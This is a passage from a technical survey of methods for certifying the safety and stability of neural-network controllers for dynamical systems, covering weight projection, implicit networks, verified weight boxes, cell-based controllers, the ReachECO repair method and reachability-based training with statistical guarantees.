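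The computation needed for the projection grows with the sixth power of the combined number of state variables and neurons, so doubling both multiplies it by 64. Larger networks also performed worse on the pendulum, although they can represent everything a smaller one can. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the average score was 0.00 with 8 neurons, 0.05 with 16 and 0.27 with 32. Projecting only after every twentieth update saved time but worsened the score from 0.02 to 0.23.

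Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, train neural-network observers, which estimate a system's state and disturbances from measurements, without using semidefinite programs during most of the training. They first penalize violations of the Lyapunov condition at sampled points. Then they penalize the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in the full condition until that eigenvalue is negative, which makes the certificate valid everywhere. They report much faster training than with the full condition from the start, but they do not prove that training will always succeed.

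Tighter bounds on the neurons would make the certified set larger. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds that link a neuron's behavior at different time steps. According to the paper, existing training methods still use bounds for one step at a time.

It is also possible to avoid the projection by choosing parameters for which every value is stable. In the one-neuron example, a designer could set

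k = 1 − ρ·tanh(α) and w = ρ·(tanh(α) − tanh(β)),

and train α and β without any constraint, since 1 − k and 1 − k − w then always lie between −ρ and ρ. *React to Surprises* (2025) develops a stable-by-design approach for recurrent networks. Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2026), in *LMI-Net*, build the projection into the network as a final layer. They use it to produce controllers together with their certificates for a family of linear systems with disturbances.

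### Implicit networks

An ordinary network computes its layers in order. In an implicit network, the hidden neurons can depend on one another in loops, so their outputs η are the solution of an equation. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, study controllers of the form

η = φ(Wη + Uy + b), u = Ky + Vη + d,

where y is the measurement and φ applies an activation function to each entry. Such an equation may have several solutions or none. With a single ReLU neuron, η = max(0, 2η − 1) is true for both η = 0 and η = 1, whereas η = max(0, 2η + 1) has no solution.

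To prevent this, Calafiore and El Ghaoui limit the norm ‖W‖∞, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of W. After each training update, they replace W with

Π_κ(W) = the matrix M that minimizes ‖M − W‖_F subject to ‖M‖∞ ≤ κ, with κ < 1.

The subscript F means that the distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries. The rows do not affect one another, so the program can project each one separately. If the absolute values in a row sum to more than κ, the projection moves every entry toward zero by the same amount, stopping any entry that reaches zero, until the sum equals κ. For κ = 0.9, the row (0.9, −0.4) becomes (0.7, −0.2).

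This guarantees exactly one output for every measurement. ReLU and tanh never increase the difference between two inputs. If the largest difference in any entry between two solutions were D, then D would be at most κD, so D must be zero. For the same reason, repeatedly evaluating the right-hand side converges to the solution.

But a unique output does not guarantee good control. One of the unconstrained networks that Junnarkar and colleagues trained in their pendulum experiment was implicit, and they kept its norm below one after every training step. This gave it a unique output for every measurement, but after training it still let the pendulum fall.

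Stability therefore needs a separate certificate. After training, Calafiore and El Ghaoui fix the weights and search for a Lyapunov function by solving a linear matrix inequality. If none exists, they train again, for example with a penalty for violating the inequality. They call this loop a heuristic. When it succeeds, it proves that a linear system with unlimited control inputs is exponentially stable from every starting state. Limited inputs can make stability from every starting state impossible. For x' = 1.5x + u with |u| ≤ 1, no controller can bring the state back from x = 2, because even u = −1 leaves it there.

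The paper's certified example is the system x' = 1.2x + u with two hidden neurons and a norm of 0.5. The certificate bounds the discounted cost by 1.3006·x_0², about 21% above the exact cost of 1.0744·x_0². It also implies that the state shrinks by at least half at each step, although it actually shrinks by more than 98%. Reversing the signs in V would leave W and its norm unchanged, but the state would then grow by a factor of about 2.4 per step.

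They chose these weights by hand, and their other examples use ordinary networks with W = 0, also without training. The examples give no evidence about how the projection affects learning. The projection could be unnecessarily restrictive. An ordinary deep network written in this form always has a unique output, but the sums in its rows can exceed one, and the projection would then shrink its weights. Calafiore and El Ghaoui also give a weaker condition that all such networks satisfy, but it is less convenient for projection.

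### Boxes around trained weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and it draws weights at random when it computes an output. The distributions are usually normal and therefore unbounded, so there is always some chance of drawing weights that cause a crash. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, solve this by verifying a box of weights,

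[μ₁ − ε, μ₁ + ε] × [μ₂ − ε, μ₂ + ε] × …,

where μ₁, μ₂, … are the means. The controller rejects any sample outside the box and draws again.

The certificate is an invariant set that contains all the given starting states and no unsafe ones. From any state in the set, every choice of weights in the box must keep the system in the set. This guarantees safety for all time, even if the controller draws new weights at every step, but it does not show that the system reaches a goal. A second network represents the set, and counterexamples from a verifier guide its training.

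Checking the whole set would normally involve products of unknowns, because both the weights and the neuron outputs are unknown. But a ReLU output is never negative, so the smallest and largest weights give the smallest and largest products. If a neuron outputs h, a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 contributes between 0.4h and 0.6h, and both bounds are linear in h. Lechner and colleagues can therefore use a mixed-integer linear program if the system is piecewise linear. They describe solvers for other nonlinear systems as less scalable and do not use them in their experiments.

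The table shows the largest box they could verify with their full method, in multiples of the weights' standard deviation σ.

| System | Random weights | Largest ε | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | all but the first layer | 2σ | 760 s |
| Unstable linear system | all layers | 0.5σ | 96 s |
| Pendulum | all but the first layer | 2σ | 40 s |
| Pendulum | all layers | 1.5σ | 877 s |
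| Collision avoidance | all but the first layer | 2σ | 154 s |
| Collision avoidance | all layers | 1.5σ | 225 s |

The systems have only two or three state variables. For the linear system, the starting states have both coordinates between −0.6 and 0.6, and a state is unsafe if either coordinate reaches 1.2 in absolute value.

Even a box that extends 2σ on either side of each weight's mean excludes most samples from a large network. A normally distributed weight falls within 2σ of its mean about 95% of the time, but 100 independent weights all fall within 2σ of their means less than 1% of the time. If the weights are independent, the controller can avoid most of the wasted sampling by redrawing only the weights that fall outside their intervals.

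A certified box is also useful for ordinary training. Lechner and colleagues propose clipping each weight to its interval after every gradient step, so that a safe controller stays safe as it improves. This projection is much simpler than solving a linear or semidefinite program.

The size of the box reflects the safety margin of the controller at its center, which has little to do with how useful that controller is. In the two-cell example, suppose both cells use the same law u = kx + b at the center of the box. Around the law u = 0.5, which always reaches the goal, a half-width of 0.12 is safe but 0.13 is not, because the state could pass 4. Around u = −0.5x + 1.15, a half-width of 0.3 is safe, so a designer who looked only for the largest box would choose this law over the first, even though it gets stuck at x = 2.3.

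More recent work gives each weight its own interval. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin, 2025) searches for the largest region around a model's weights in which every point meets a specification. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies this to reinforcement learning. It starts with a safe controller and maximizes the volume of a box around the controller's weights. Every controller with weights in the box must choose a safe action in every state where some action is unsafe. The method then trains the controller for a new task and clips the weights to the box after each update.

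The experiments used small grid worlds, with ten runs for each method. In one world, the controller had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and the holes were in different places in the new task. The table shows how the controllers performed on the old task after being retrained on the new one.

| Training on the new task | Critical states with a safe action | Episodes without a fall |
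|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 88% | 10% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% |
| Clipping to the certified box | 100% | 100% |

All three methods solved the new task in every run, but the guarantee covers only the old task. It holds from any starting state that is not itself unsafe, and it requires finitely many states and a list of unsafe actions.

### Comparison with a safe family

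| | Property proved | Starting states | Systems | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Shoukry | avoids obstacles; reaching the goal needs a later check | all safe cells, found by the method | known, possibly nonlinear | one per safe cell, some shared |
| Gu and colleagues | stability | all, if the system is linear | linear, or nonlinear within known bounds | one |
| Calafiore and El Ghaoui | unique output; stability needs a later check | all | linear | one |
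| Lechner and colleagues | avoids unsafe states | a set fixed in advance | piecewise linear in the experiments | one, plus one for the certificate |

Stability methods handle more state variables. The power grid has 20 state variables, and even splitting the range of each in half would produce more than a million cells. Gu and colleagues controlled it with a single small network, although their model of the grid was linear.

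A stability certificate does not rule out collisions on the way to the target. In the one-neuron example with ρ = 0.8, the weights k = 1.5 and w = 0.3 satisfy all the inequalities, but from x = 1.5 they send the state to about 4.8, outside the permitted range. The certificate does guarantee that the state never leaves a region of the form V ≤ c once it is inside, so if such a region contains no obstacle, every trajectory that starts there is safe.

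With V = e², these regions are intervals centered on the target. When the target is 3.5, the largest safe interval is essentially the goal itself. Moving the target to 3.1 extends the interval down to 2.2, but no target inside the goal gives an interval that reaches into cell A, whereas the safe family covers all of A and B. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection (2025)* constrains training so that, from every state in a certified region, the control input is permitted, the next state stays in the region, and the Lyapunov function decreases.

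Lechner and colleagues represent their invariant set with a network, so it can have a more complicated shape and go around obstacles. But one box of weights has to work everywhere in the set, while a safe family can use different control laws in different cells.

The approaches can also be combined. In the two-cell example, a designer could keep the system safe after it reaches the goal by using any controller from the one-neuron parallelogram there, because every such controller brings each state in the goal closer to 3.5 at each step.

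## Controllers that act on cells, and their repair

An ordinary network gives a different control input at almost every state, so a verifier has to bound its output over sets of states. This step is unnecessary if the network gives a single control input for each cell.

### An input layer that rounds the state

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, insert an extra layer between the measured state and the first hidden layer. Suppose that the range of the state variable x_i starts at L_i and that each interval is d_i wide. The layer replaces x_i with the two ends of the interval that contains it,

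l_i = L_i + d_i · ⌊(x_i − L_i) / d_i⌋ and h_i = l_i + d_i,

where ⌊z⌋ is z rounded down to a whole number. With intervals 0.1 wide that start at zero, the state (0.35, 0.25) becomes the four numbers 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. Every other state in the same cell produces the same four numbers, so the rest of the network must give it the same control input.

Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train such a network as long as it leaves the extra layer unchanged. Rounding does not interfere with training, even though its zero slope between jumps blocks gradients, because no trainable weights come before it.

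In the two-cell example, the network reduces to two numbers, one control input for A and one for B. One such controller, with u = 0.9 in A and u = 0.6 in B, reaches the goal from both cells. The main drawback is that the control input can no longer vary within a cell, so it cannot bring nearby states closer together as u = −0.5x + 1.2 does in A.

### Reachability analysis with exact network outputs

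A conventional verifier over-approximates both the network and the dynamics at every step, and the errors accumulate. In an example with two state variables from Tian and colleagues, the existing tool Polar approximated the network by a polynomial. The error bound on this approximation grew from 0.98 at the third step to 4.47 at the fourth, while the bound for the dynamics grew from 0.17 to 0.46.

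Their own tool, BBReach, needs no approximation of the network. It starts with a box of states and repeats four operations:

1. Cut each box along the cell boundaries.
2. Run the network on one state from each piece, which gives the exact control input for the whole piece.
3. Over-approximate the states that the system reaches from the piece under this constant control input.
4. Merge neighboring boxes into larger ones.

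In one worked example, a piece covers x₁ from 0.15 to 0.2 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.3. The dynamics are dx₁/dt = x₂ − x₁³ and dx₂/dt = u. With u = 0.5 and a step of 0.1, the successor box covers x₁ from 0.172 to 0.232 and x₂ from 0.25 to 0.35. Merging boxes then adds some unreachable states, but without it their number would grow rapidly.

BBReach only needs to run the network, so the type of network doesn't matter and its size hardly affects the running time. The tests used seven control tasks with two to six state variables and four networks for each task. BBReach proved the reach-avoid specification in all 28 cases, compared with 24 for Polar and 11 for Verisig 2.0, which does not support the 14 ReLU networks. On a cruise-control task whose network had four layers of 100 neurons, BBReach took 15 seconds on one core, Polar 677 and Verisig 2.0 2,617. BBReach was slower than both on some small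 networks whose tasks required a fine grid.

The tools verified different networks, because only BBReach used networks with the extra layer. The starting sets were also small. In one task with three state variables, the set was 0.02 wide in each direction and the cells were 0.2 wide, so the results are weak evidence about coverage.

The extra layer added less than eight seconds to the training time for each task. Over five training runs per task, the rewards with and without the layer were similar, but Tian and colleagues published them only as curves, so a small loss in reward would be hard to measure.

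### Choosing the cells during training

The designer must choose BBReach's cell size in advance. Trainify, another tool from 2022, adjusts the cell size during training. Kresse and colleagues describe Trainify as a loop that refines the grid until the controller meets its objectives.

Trainify first trains a network on large cells. It then builds a graph of which cells the closed loop can reach from each cell and checks the graph against a temporal-logic formula. If the check fails, it splits the cells where the violation occurs and continues training on the new grid. For example, if a car may fail to reach a hilltop from a cell with positions between 0 and 0.2, Trainify would split that cell at 0.1.

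To limit the number of cells, Trainify splits them only along variables that appear in the formula. This can miss the cause of a failure when that cause is a variable outside the formula. A formula about obstacles includes a robot's position but usually not its heading, although the heading may determine whether the robot can still turn away. Trainify also splits cells without checking whether the violation is real, so it may refine the grid unnecessarily.

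In experiments on six control tasks, the tool's final networks met all the specified properties. Their average reward was higher than with ordinary training in four of ten comparisons, equal in four and lower in two, and the differences were very small. In general, the loop of training and checking is not guaranteed to end, because each round of training can change the control input in cells that passed the previous check. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) motivates its own alternative by listing inefficient training and suboptimal rewards among the problems of methods that verify during training.

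### Controllers that compile to circuits

A network with a rounding layer still uses ordinary arithmetic after that layer. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) replace this arithmetic with small lookup tables, so the trained controller is a digital circuit.

The controller first compares each state variable with a list of thresholds and outputs one bit per threshold, which is 1 if the variable has reached it. With thresholds at 1, 2 and 3, the value 2.4 becomes 1, 1, 0. This encoding, called a thermometer code because the ones fill up from one end, divides the state space into cells as the rounding layer does.

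The bits then pass through two layers of lookup tables. Each table reads six bits from the previous layer and stores a one-bit answer for each of their 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Finally, the controller counts the ones among the tables assigned to each control input. If s of N tables output a one, the control input is

u = α · (s/N − 1/2) + β,

with trained numbers α and β. Some training algorithms also limit the result to a fixed range. The controller for the two-cell example needs only one threshold, at x = 2, and one table that inverts the resulting bit. The table outputs 1 in A and 0 in B, so α = 0.3 and β = 0.75 give the control inputs 0.9 and 0.6.

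Gradient descent cannot adjust a table directly, because a small change in a number either leaves a bit unchanged or flips it. Kresse and Lampert therefore use a surrogate gradient, which uses the table's entries at all its addresses to estimate the effect of a change. Training also chooses which bits each table reads. The finished tables translate into hardware without rounding any weights, so a proof about the controller also holds for the circuit. On a small programmable chip, the main circuit took two or three clock cycles and about two nanojoules to compute a control input.

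They measured the loss of performance on five simulated robots, training ten controllers of each type per robot. The table gives median total rewards.

| Robot | Ordinary network | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,600 | 5,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 7,500 |
| Hopper | 2,800 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,100 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The only large loss was on HalfCheetah, where the robot learned to run but ran more slowly. Increasing the number of tables per layer from 1,024 to 16,384 and using 255 thresholds per variable raised its reward to about 10,300, so most of the loss came from limited capacity. Training also takes far more computation than running the finished circuit, and Kresse and Lampert consider it feasible only in simulation for now.

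Good performance on these robots does not show that their controllers can be verified. The humanoid has 376 measured variables with 64 intervals each, which gives 64³⁷⁶ cells. The trained controllers used about 275 of these variables on average, which still leaves far too many cells to list. The verification experiments below use systems with two or four state variables.

### Finding the step where a repair is possible

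Retraining a controller that fails verification changes weights that affect many states, so it can cause new failures. Kresse and colleagues instead propose ReachECO, a repair method that changes the control input only in selected cells. They named it after engineering change orders, which are small patches to an existing circuit design.

Preventing a collision often requires changing a control input earlier than the last one. In the cruise-control task, a car approaches a vehicle that travels at constant speed. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds and can decelerate the car by at most 100 m/s². Suppose the gap is 20 meters and the car is closing it at 60 m/s. Stopping the approach takes 60²/(2 · 100) = 18 meters, so the car can still avoid a collision. If it doesn't brake, the gap shrinks to 14, 8 and 2 meters over the next three steps, and a collision follows. Braking after the first of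 these steps is too late, because stopping the approach still takes 18 meters and only 14 remain.

ReachECO finds the problem by forward reachability analysis with its own version of BBReach. It then works backward:

- From the 2-meter gap, it looks for a control input that is safe for one step and finds none.
- From the 8-meter gap, it looks for two safe steps and again finds none.
- From the 14-meter gap, full braking gives gaps of 8.5, 4 and 0.5 meters, which is three safe steps.

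This repair only postpones the collision, so the next forward analysis fails too. The search then returns to the 20-meter gap, where full braking stops the approach with 2 meters to spare.

The real search uses boxes of states. A control input may lead from one box to several others, and each of those needs its own safe continuation. A step counts as safe only if every state the system passes through between two controller updates also avoids the unsafe region. ReachECO merges boxes to save time, as BBReach does, but when a merged box fails, it repeats the calculation without merging to check whether the failure was a false alarm.

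ReachECO can also record losing states, from which every available control input eventually leads to a violation. It then treats these states as unsafe, which shortens later searches. For starting gaps of up to 30 meters, this reduced the average time for verification and repair from 163 to 29 seconds. The losing states play the same role as the unsafe cells from Sun and Shoukry's backward search, but ReachECO finds losing states only where a controller has failed.

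### Combining the repairs

Repairs for two failures may require different control inputs in the same cell, such as steering a car left for one and right for the other. ReachECO therefore keeps all the safe continuations it finds for each failure and chooses among them jointly.

It encodes the choice as a problem for a constraint solver. For each cell q and candidate control input a, the variable w_qa is 1 if the controller uses a in q and 0 otherwise. The variables for each cell must add up to 1. For every failure, the chosen control inputs must follow one of the stored continuations to its end. The solver searches for a solution close to the original controller, and after 60 seconds it accepts the best it has found.

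If repairs conflict, ReachECO moves them one step earlier, where different control inputs may steer the system away from the cell where they conflict. It can also drop older repairs in favor of new ones that apply at the starting states. ReachECO returns "unknown" if a conflict involves only repairs at the starting states, or if no safe continuation exists from those states.

After each repair, the forward analysis resumes from the earliest step that the change could affect. It succeeds if it reaches the time limit without a violation, or if the set of reachable states stops growing, which proves safety for all time.

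The final controller is

Ψ'(x) = Ψ(x) + Σ_q g_q(x) · Δ_q,

where the sum runs over the repaired cells, g_q(x) is 1 inside cell q and 0 elsewhere, and Δ_q is the correction. The thermometer code already contains the bits that identify a cell, so a small additional circuit can look up the correction and add it to the count of ones. The control input in every other cell stays exactly the same.

### What the theorems guarantee

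Kresse and colleagues prove three results about ReachECO. The first is soundness, meaning that a controller ReachECO returns as certified keeps the system out of the unsafe region from the given starting states, either up to the time limit or forever. If the task has a goal, the guarantee ends when the system reaches it.

The second result is that the repair procedure terminates if there are finitely many cells and candidate control inputs, the time limit is finite, and the solver always finds a joint repair when one exists. It terminates because each successful repair rules out the controller that just failed, and there are only finitely many controllers on the grid. This argument gives no useful bound on the running time. The grid for the car task below has 40,000 cells with about nine choices each, so there are up to 9⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ controllers.

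The third result is completeness relative to the abstraction. If some controller on the same grid passes all the safety checks up to the time limit, including those against the losing states ReachECO has recorded, then ReachECO will return a certified controller, provided it tries every possible control input. The checks use over-approximations, so an "unknown" output does not mean that no safe controller exists.

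Kresse and colleagues call exhaustive search largely aspirational. In practice, ReachECO tries only a short list of control inputs, so the theorem covers only repairs that use inputs from that list.

### Results on three systems

ReachECO certified every controller in all three tasks. The cruise-control figures are averages for the version that was given only the unsafe region and tried only full braking.

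| | Cruise control | Spacecraft docking | Car with obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Controllers | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Cells changed | 153 | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 39 |
| Time | 19 s | 15, 23 and 65 min | 42 s |

Before repair, the cruise-control controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of 1,000 test runs. Afterward there were no crashes, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, largely because the reward penalizes collisions heavily. The proof holds for all time, and the starting set covered about 96% of the states with a gap below 100 meters from which an approaching car can still avoid a collision.

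Full braking was an easy choice here because it is the best response to any imminent collision. When ReachECO had to choose from 11 control inputs without knowing the losing states in advance, the search was infeasible for gaps of up to 100 meters. It required looking at least 11 steps ahead, and there are 11¹¹ (about 285 billion) input sequences of that length.

Kresse and colleagues also tested several alternatives on this task. Some methods used the exact set of losing states, while others used only the unsafe region. The last column shows the share of states in which the control input changed at all.

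| Method | Information | Certified | Time | States changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | losing states | yes | 2 s | 8% |
| Retraining on failures, lookup tables | losing states | yes | 25 s | 97% |
| Retraining on failures, ReLU network | losing states | yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| Local patches, ReLU network | losing states | not checked | 88 s | 1% |
| ReachECO, full braking only | unsafe region | yes | 19 s | 13% |
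| Training with a safety reward, ReLU network | unsafe region | no | 47 s | 41% |

Retraining affected many more states, but for the ReLU network most of the changes were small. They averaged 0.036 on a scale where full braking is 1, the same as for ReachECO with the same information. The local patches changed the fewest states, partly because the ReLU network was safer to begin with. The verifier did not support the patched network, so it is unknown whether that repair succeeded. Training with a safety reward left some collisions in every run.

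The docking task has about 690 million cells. One of the three controllers violated a speed limit in 24% of test runs from the starting set. ReachECO had to change fewer than one cell in 200,000 to certify it, but the patch almost doubled the size of the circuit. The analysis continued for more than 850 steps, until all the computed sets had entered the docking region, so it proves arrival as well as safety.

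No entrant in a 2025 verification competition certified the full starting region of the original docking benchmark, even though that region is smaller than the one used here. But the competition used a fixed conventional network, while Kresse and colleagues trained controllers that suited their verifier. The guarantee covers only runs that begin in the starting set. One controller that needed no repair within that set failed in about 4% of runs that began farther away.

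The car showed no failures in 1,000 sampled runs but did not pass verification. Its repair required 1,453 searches, only seven of which had to look three steps ahead. The sampled runs almost never visited some of the repaired cells, so it is unclear whether those repairs were necessary.

Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as the most important remaining challenge. Their over-approximations are fairly coarse and specific to each task, so applying ReachECO to a new system takes extra work.

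### Repair compared with a constraint during training

Sun and Shoukry analyze every cell with every controller box before training, but the result also identifies the safe starting states and remains valid after retraining. ReachECO takes the starting set as given and analyzes only the states that the controller can reach from it, plus the alternatives that ReachECO tries. Any later training requires a new analysis.

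The savings in computing time can be large when the controller uses only a small part of a fine grid. At the speed of the 2021 experiments, one processor core would need almost five days to compute the successor sets of a single controller box for all 690 million docking cells. ReachECO took at most 65 minutes per controller, though it ran on a graphics processor. Sun and Shoukry could probably use far fewer cells for the same task, because their control laws can vary within a cell.

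Analyzing fewer states also narrows the guarantee. In the two-cell example, suppose the starting set is [2.5, 3] and the controller uses u = 0.6 in B. Every starting state reaches the goal in one step, so ReachECO would never analyze A. The certificate would still be correct even if the network drove the system into the obstacle from A.

The methods also differ in how much of the learned behavior they preserve. Weight projection can change the control input throughout a cell, even if the trained network was already safe. The network can then adapt to the constraint through further training. ReachECO leaves unrepaired cells unchanged. In repaired cells, it chooses safe control inputs close to the old ones, without considering the reward.

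As a result, a repair can make a controller safe but unable to reach the goal. Suppose the system starts in [1.5, 1.9] and the controller uses u = −0.1 in A, which slowly moves the state into the obstacle. The smallest safe change is to u = 0, which keeps every state where it is, so the system never reaches the goal. Under Sun and Shoukry's method, retraining the local network for A could fix this, since box P1 also contains laws that move the state toward the goal.

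The two approaches could work well together. When ReachECO started with all the losing states for gaps of up to 30 meters, its time fell from 29 to 3 seconds because it never had to search more than one step ahead. For other systems, a backward search from the obstacles could supply a conservative estimate of the losing states. A repair could then use any control input that keeps the next state inside the safe cells and avoids obstacles on the way there.

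## Using reachable sets and counterexamples as training signals

Verification can also guide training without restricting the weights. Training can use a loss term computed from reachable sets or add a verifier's counterexamples to the training data. This makes a safe network more likely but doesn't guarantee one, because training can still produce unsafe weights. A guarantee requires verifying the trained network or using a filter that corrects its output at run time.

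### Working backward from the goal

In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) begin with a planned trajectory that avoids the obstacles and ends in the goal after N steps. They then work backward from the goal. For each time step k, they compute a set Λ_k of states from which some permitted control input leads into Λ_{k+1} for every disturbance within a given bound. A controller that always picks such an input takes the system from any state in Λ₀ through all the sets and into the goal.

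FABRIC's backward sets describe what a given controller does. The sets Λ_k are defined before the controller, so they show that a suitable input exists, but not that a network will learn to output it.

In the two-cell example, suppose x' = x + u + w, with u between −0.6 and 0.6 and a disturbance w between −0.1 and 0.1. To land in the goal [3, 4] despite the disturbance, the controller has to choose u so that x + u is in [3.1, 3.9]. It can do this from any state in [2.5, 4]. One step earlier, x + u has to be in [2.6, 3.9], which is possible from any state in [2, 4]. Each backward step extends the set by 0.5, so four steps cover all of A and B.

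For a nonlinear system, Xu and colleagues replace f with a linear approximation Ax + Bu + c around each point of the planned trajectory. The backward set is then

Λ_k = { x in T_k : Ax + Bu + c lies in Ψ_{k+1} for some permitted u }.

T_k is an obstacle-free box around the planned state, and Ψ_{k+1} is Λ_{k+1} shrunk to allow for the disturbance and the approximation error. Bounds on the second derivatives of f give an upper bound on this error. Each set is a zonotope, a polytope of all points p + Gz, where p is its center, G is a matrix and every entry of z lies between −1 and 1. Where the exact set is too complicated, the program computes a smaller one, because a larger one would include states with no suitable input.

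### A loss that pushes states through the sets

Each time step has its own network μ_k, built so that it returns the planned input at the planned state. The loss measures where the next state lands relative to the next set:

d(x) = G⁺ · (f(x, μ_k(x)) − p).

Here p is the center of the next set, G is its matrix after shrinking by the disturbance, and G⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of G. If no entry of d(x) is larger than 1 in size, the next state lies in Λ_{k+1} under every disturbance. With ‖d‖ for the largest entry in size, training minimizes the average of

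‖d‖ + λ · exp(max(‖d‖ − 1, 0))

over sampled states, plus a small penalty for straying from the planned input.

When the example controller's target is [2.6, 3.9], the center is 3.25 and the half-width is 0.65. From x = 2.1, the input 0.3 gives d ≈ −1.31 and misses the target, while 0.6 gives d ≈ −0.85 and reaches it. The first term of the loss keeps pulling the state toward the center even after it is inside the target, which explains why different trajectories converge on the planned one in the experiments.

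The training data contains 70 states per time step, many near the boundary of the set, where steering to the next set is hardest. Xu and colleagues state that the trained network has no formal guarantee. They consider reachability tools impractical for providing one because the tools handle only short time horizons and few state variables. A verifier could avoid the horizon limit by checking for each k separately that the network takes all of Λ_k into the shrunken Λ_{k+1}. Each check would cover a single step, so over-approximation errors would not accumulate.

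### The statistical guarantee

Xu and colleagues instead test the trained controller with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a sample of past results into a bound on the next one. They give each simulated run a score. It adds up how far the state strays from a sequence of obstacle-free boxes, plus its distance from the goal at the end, so a score of zero means success. For n runs and a chosen δ, let q be the score in position ⌈(1 − δ)(n + 1)⌉ when the scores are in ascending order. Then

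P(score of a new run ≤ q) ≥ 1 − δ.

The only assumption is that the n test runs and the new run come independently from the same distribution. The new run is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so with 1,000 test runs, the chance that it scores worse than all of them is at most 1 in 1,001.

The test system was a car with three state variables, two inputs and three obstacles. For each of three starting points, training took between seven and nine minutes, and all 1,000 runs from the surrounding set Λ₀ succeeded. The threshold q was therefore zero, which gives a 99.9% guarantee for a new run. All runs also succeeded when the experimenters enlarged one starting set by 10%, 20% and 30%. The network also reached the goal from one state outside Λ₀ where an earlier optimization-based controller found no valid input.

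The 99.9% is an average over every batch of 1,000 runs that the experiment might have produced, including batches in which a failure raises q above zero. It does not show that this particular network fails in fewer than 0.1% of runs, because a network that fails in exactly 0.1% of runs still has about a 37% chance of passing all 1,000.

The guarantee also depends on the distribution of the disturbances. The simulated disturbances were independent at each step, whereas a steady crosswind would push the car the same way at every step. A worst-case proof would cover both cases, as long as the wind stayed within the bound. However, the conformal step needs no model and works equally well with runs of a real car.

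### Differentiating through the reachable set

Training on sampled states can miss a state where the controller behaves badly. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) avoids this by using a loss that includes bounds over whole sets of states. It computes them with CROWN, a verification method that bounds each neuron's output between two affine functions of its input. For example, if a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 3, its output is at most 0.75(z + 1). Combining these bounds through the network and the dynamics gives a box that contains every possible next state. The box's limits are functions of the network's weights, so gradient descent can adjust them.

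In cell A, the law u = kx + b with k = 0 and b = −0.1 gives next states that fill [0.9, 1.9], which overlaps the obstacle by 0.1. For k above −1, the lower end of this box is 1 + k + b, so a penalty on the overlap raises both k and b. The width of the box is 1 + k, so a penalty on its size lowers k. Training has to balance the two penalties, and here it can satisfy both by raising b, which removes the overlap without widening the box.

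The full loss rewards overlap with the goal and penalizes overlap with obstacles, distance from the goal and the volume of the boxes. Another optional term penalizes changes in the box between late time steps, which encourages the system to settle. Because the boxes over-approximate the reachable states, if the trained network's boxes avoid the obstacles and end inside the goal, then the system is proven to do the same from every state in the starting set. Chaudhury and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties do not guarantee this outcome.

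In the main test, a wheeled robot started within 0.1 of a known state in each dimension. After training, its boxes reached the goal in 24 steps without touching either obstacle. A single affine law trained in the same way also avoided the obstacles in sampled runs, but its boxes touched one. In another test, two networks drove the robot almost identically, but the one trained with the larger volume penalty had much tighter boxes. A designer can therefore train a controller to be easy to verify as well as to drive well.

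In a third test, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, which proves that the robot stays in the step-22 box from then on. That box was about 5.5 by 1 in position, while the goal was 1 by 1, so the proof shows that the robot stays near the goal but not that it stays inside it. The method also worked for a quadrotor with six state variables over 20 steps. On a standard oscillator, training took 45 seconds, compared with 188 seconds for an older method that estimated the gradients numerically.

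Boxes discard the relationships between state variables. If two variables are always equal and range from 0 to 1, their difference is zero, but a box allows any difference from −1 to 1. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) keeps such relationships by using Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. The paper restricts the polynomial to linear terms, or linear terms plus a few quadratic ones, so that its size is fixed and a graphics processor can handle many sets at once.

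The training method penalizes large reachable sets and gradually increases the time horizon and the uncertainty. While the robot is moving, a planner uses the same reachable-set computation to compare maneuvers. Tests covered object pushing and quadrotor flight, including hardware trials and problems with up to 72 dimensions. The method can handle that many variables, which a grid could not, but its reachable sets start from a small region around the current state and provide no information about the rest of the state space.

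Exact sets avoid false alarms. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses zonotopes in which some entries of z can only be −1 or 1, so a single set can consist of separate pieces. The training method can therefore handle non-convex unsafe regions, but it is sensitive to its settings and spends much of its computing time inverting matrices.

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) combines set-based training with conformal prediction for a robot that acts on camera images. The method bounds how far the robot's commands deviate from the normal ones when the camera is in a new position drawn from a given distribution, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − α. A small deviation within the bound could still cause a collision near an obstacle.

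### Counterexamples as training data

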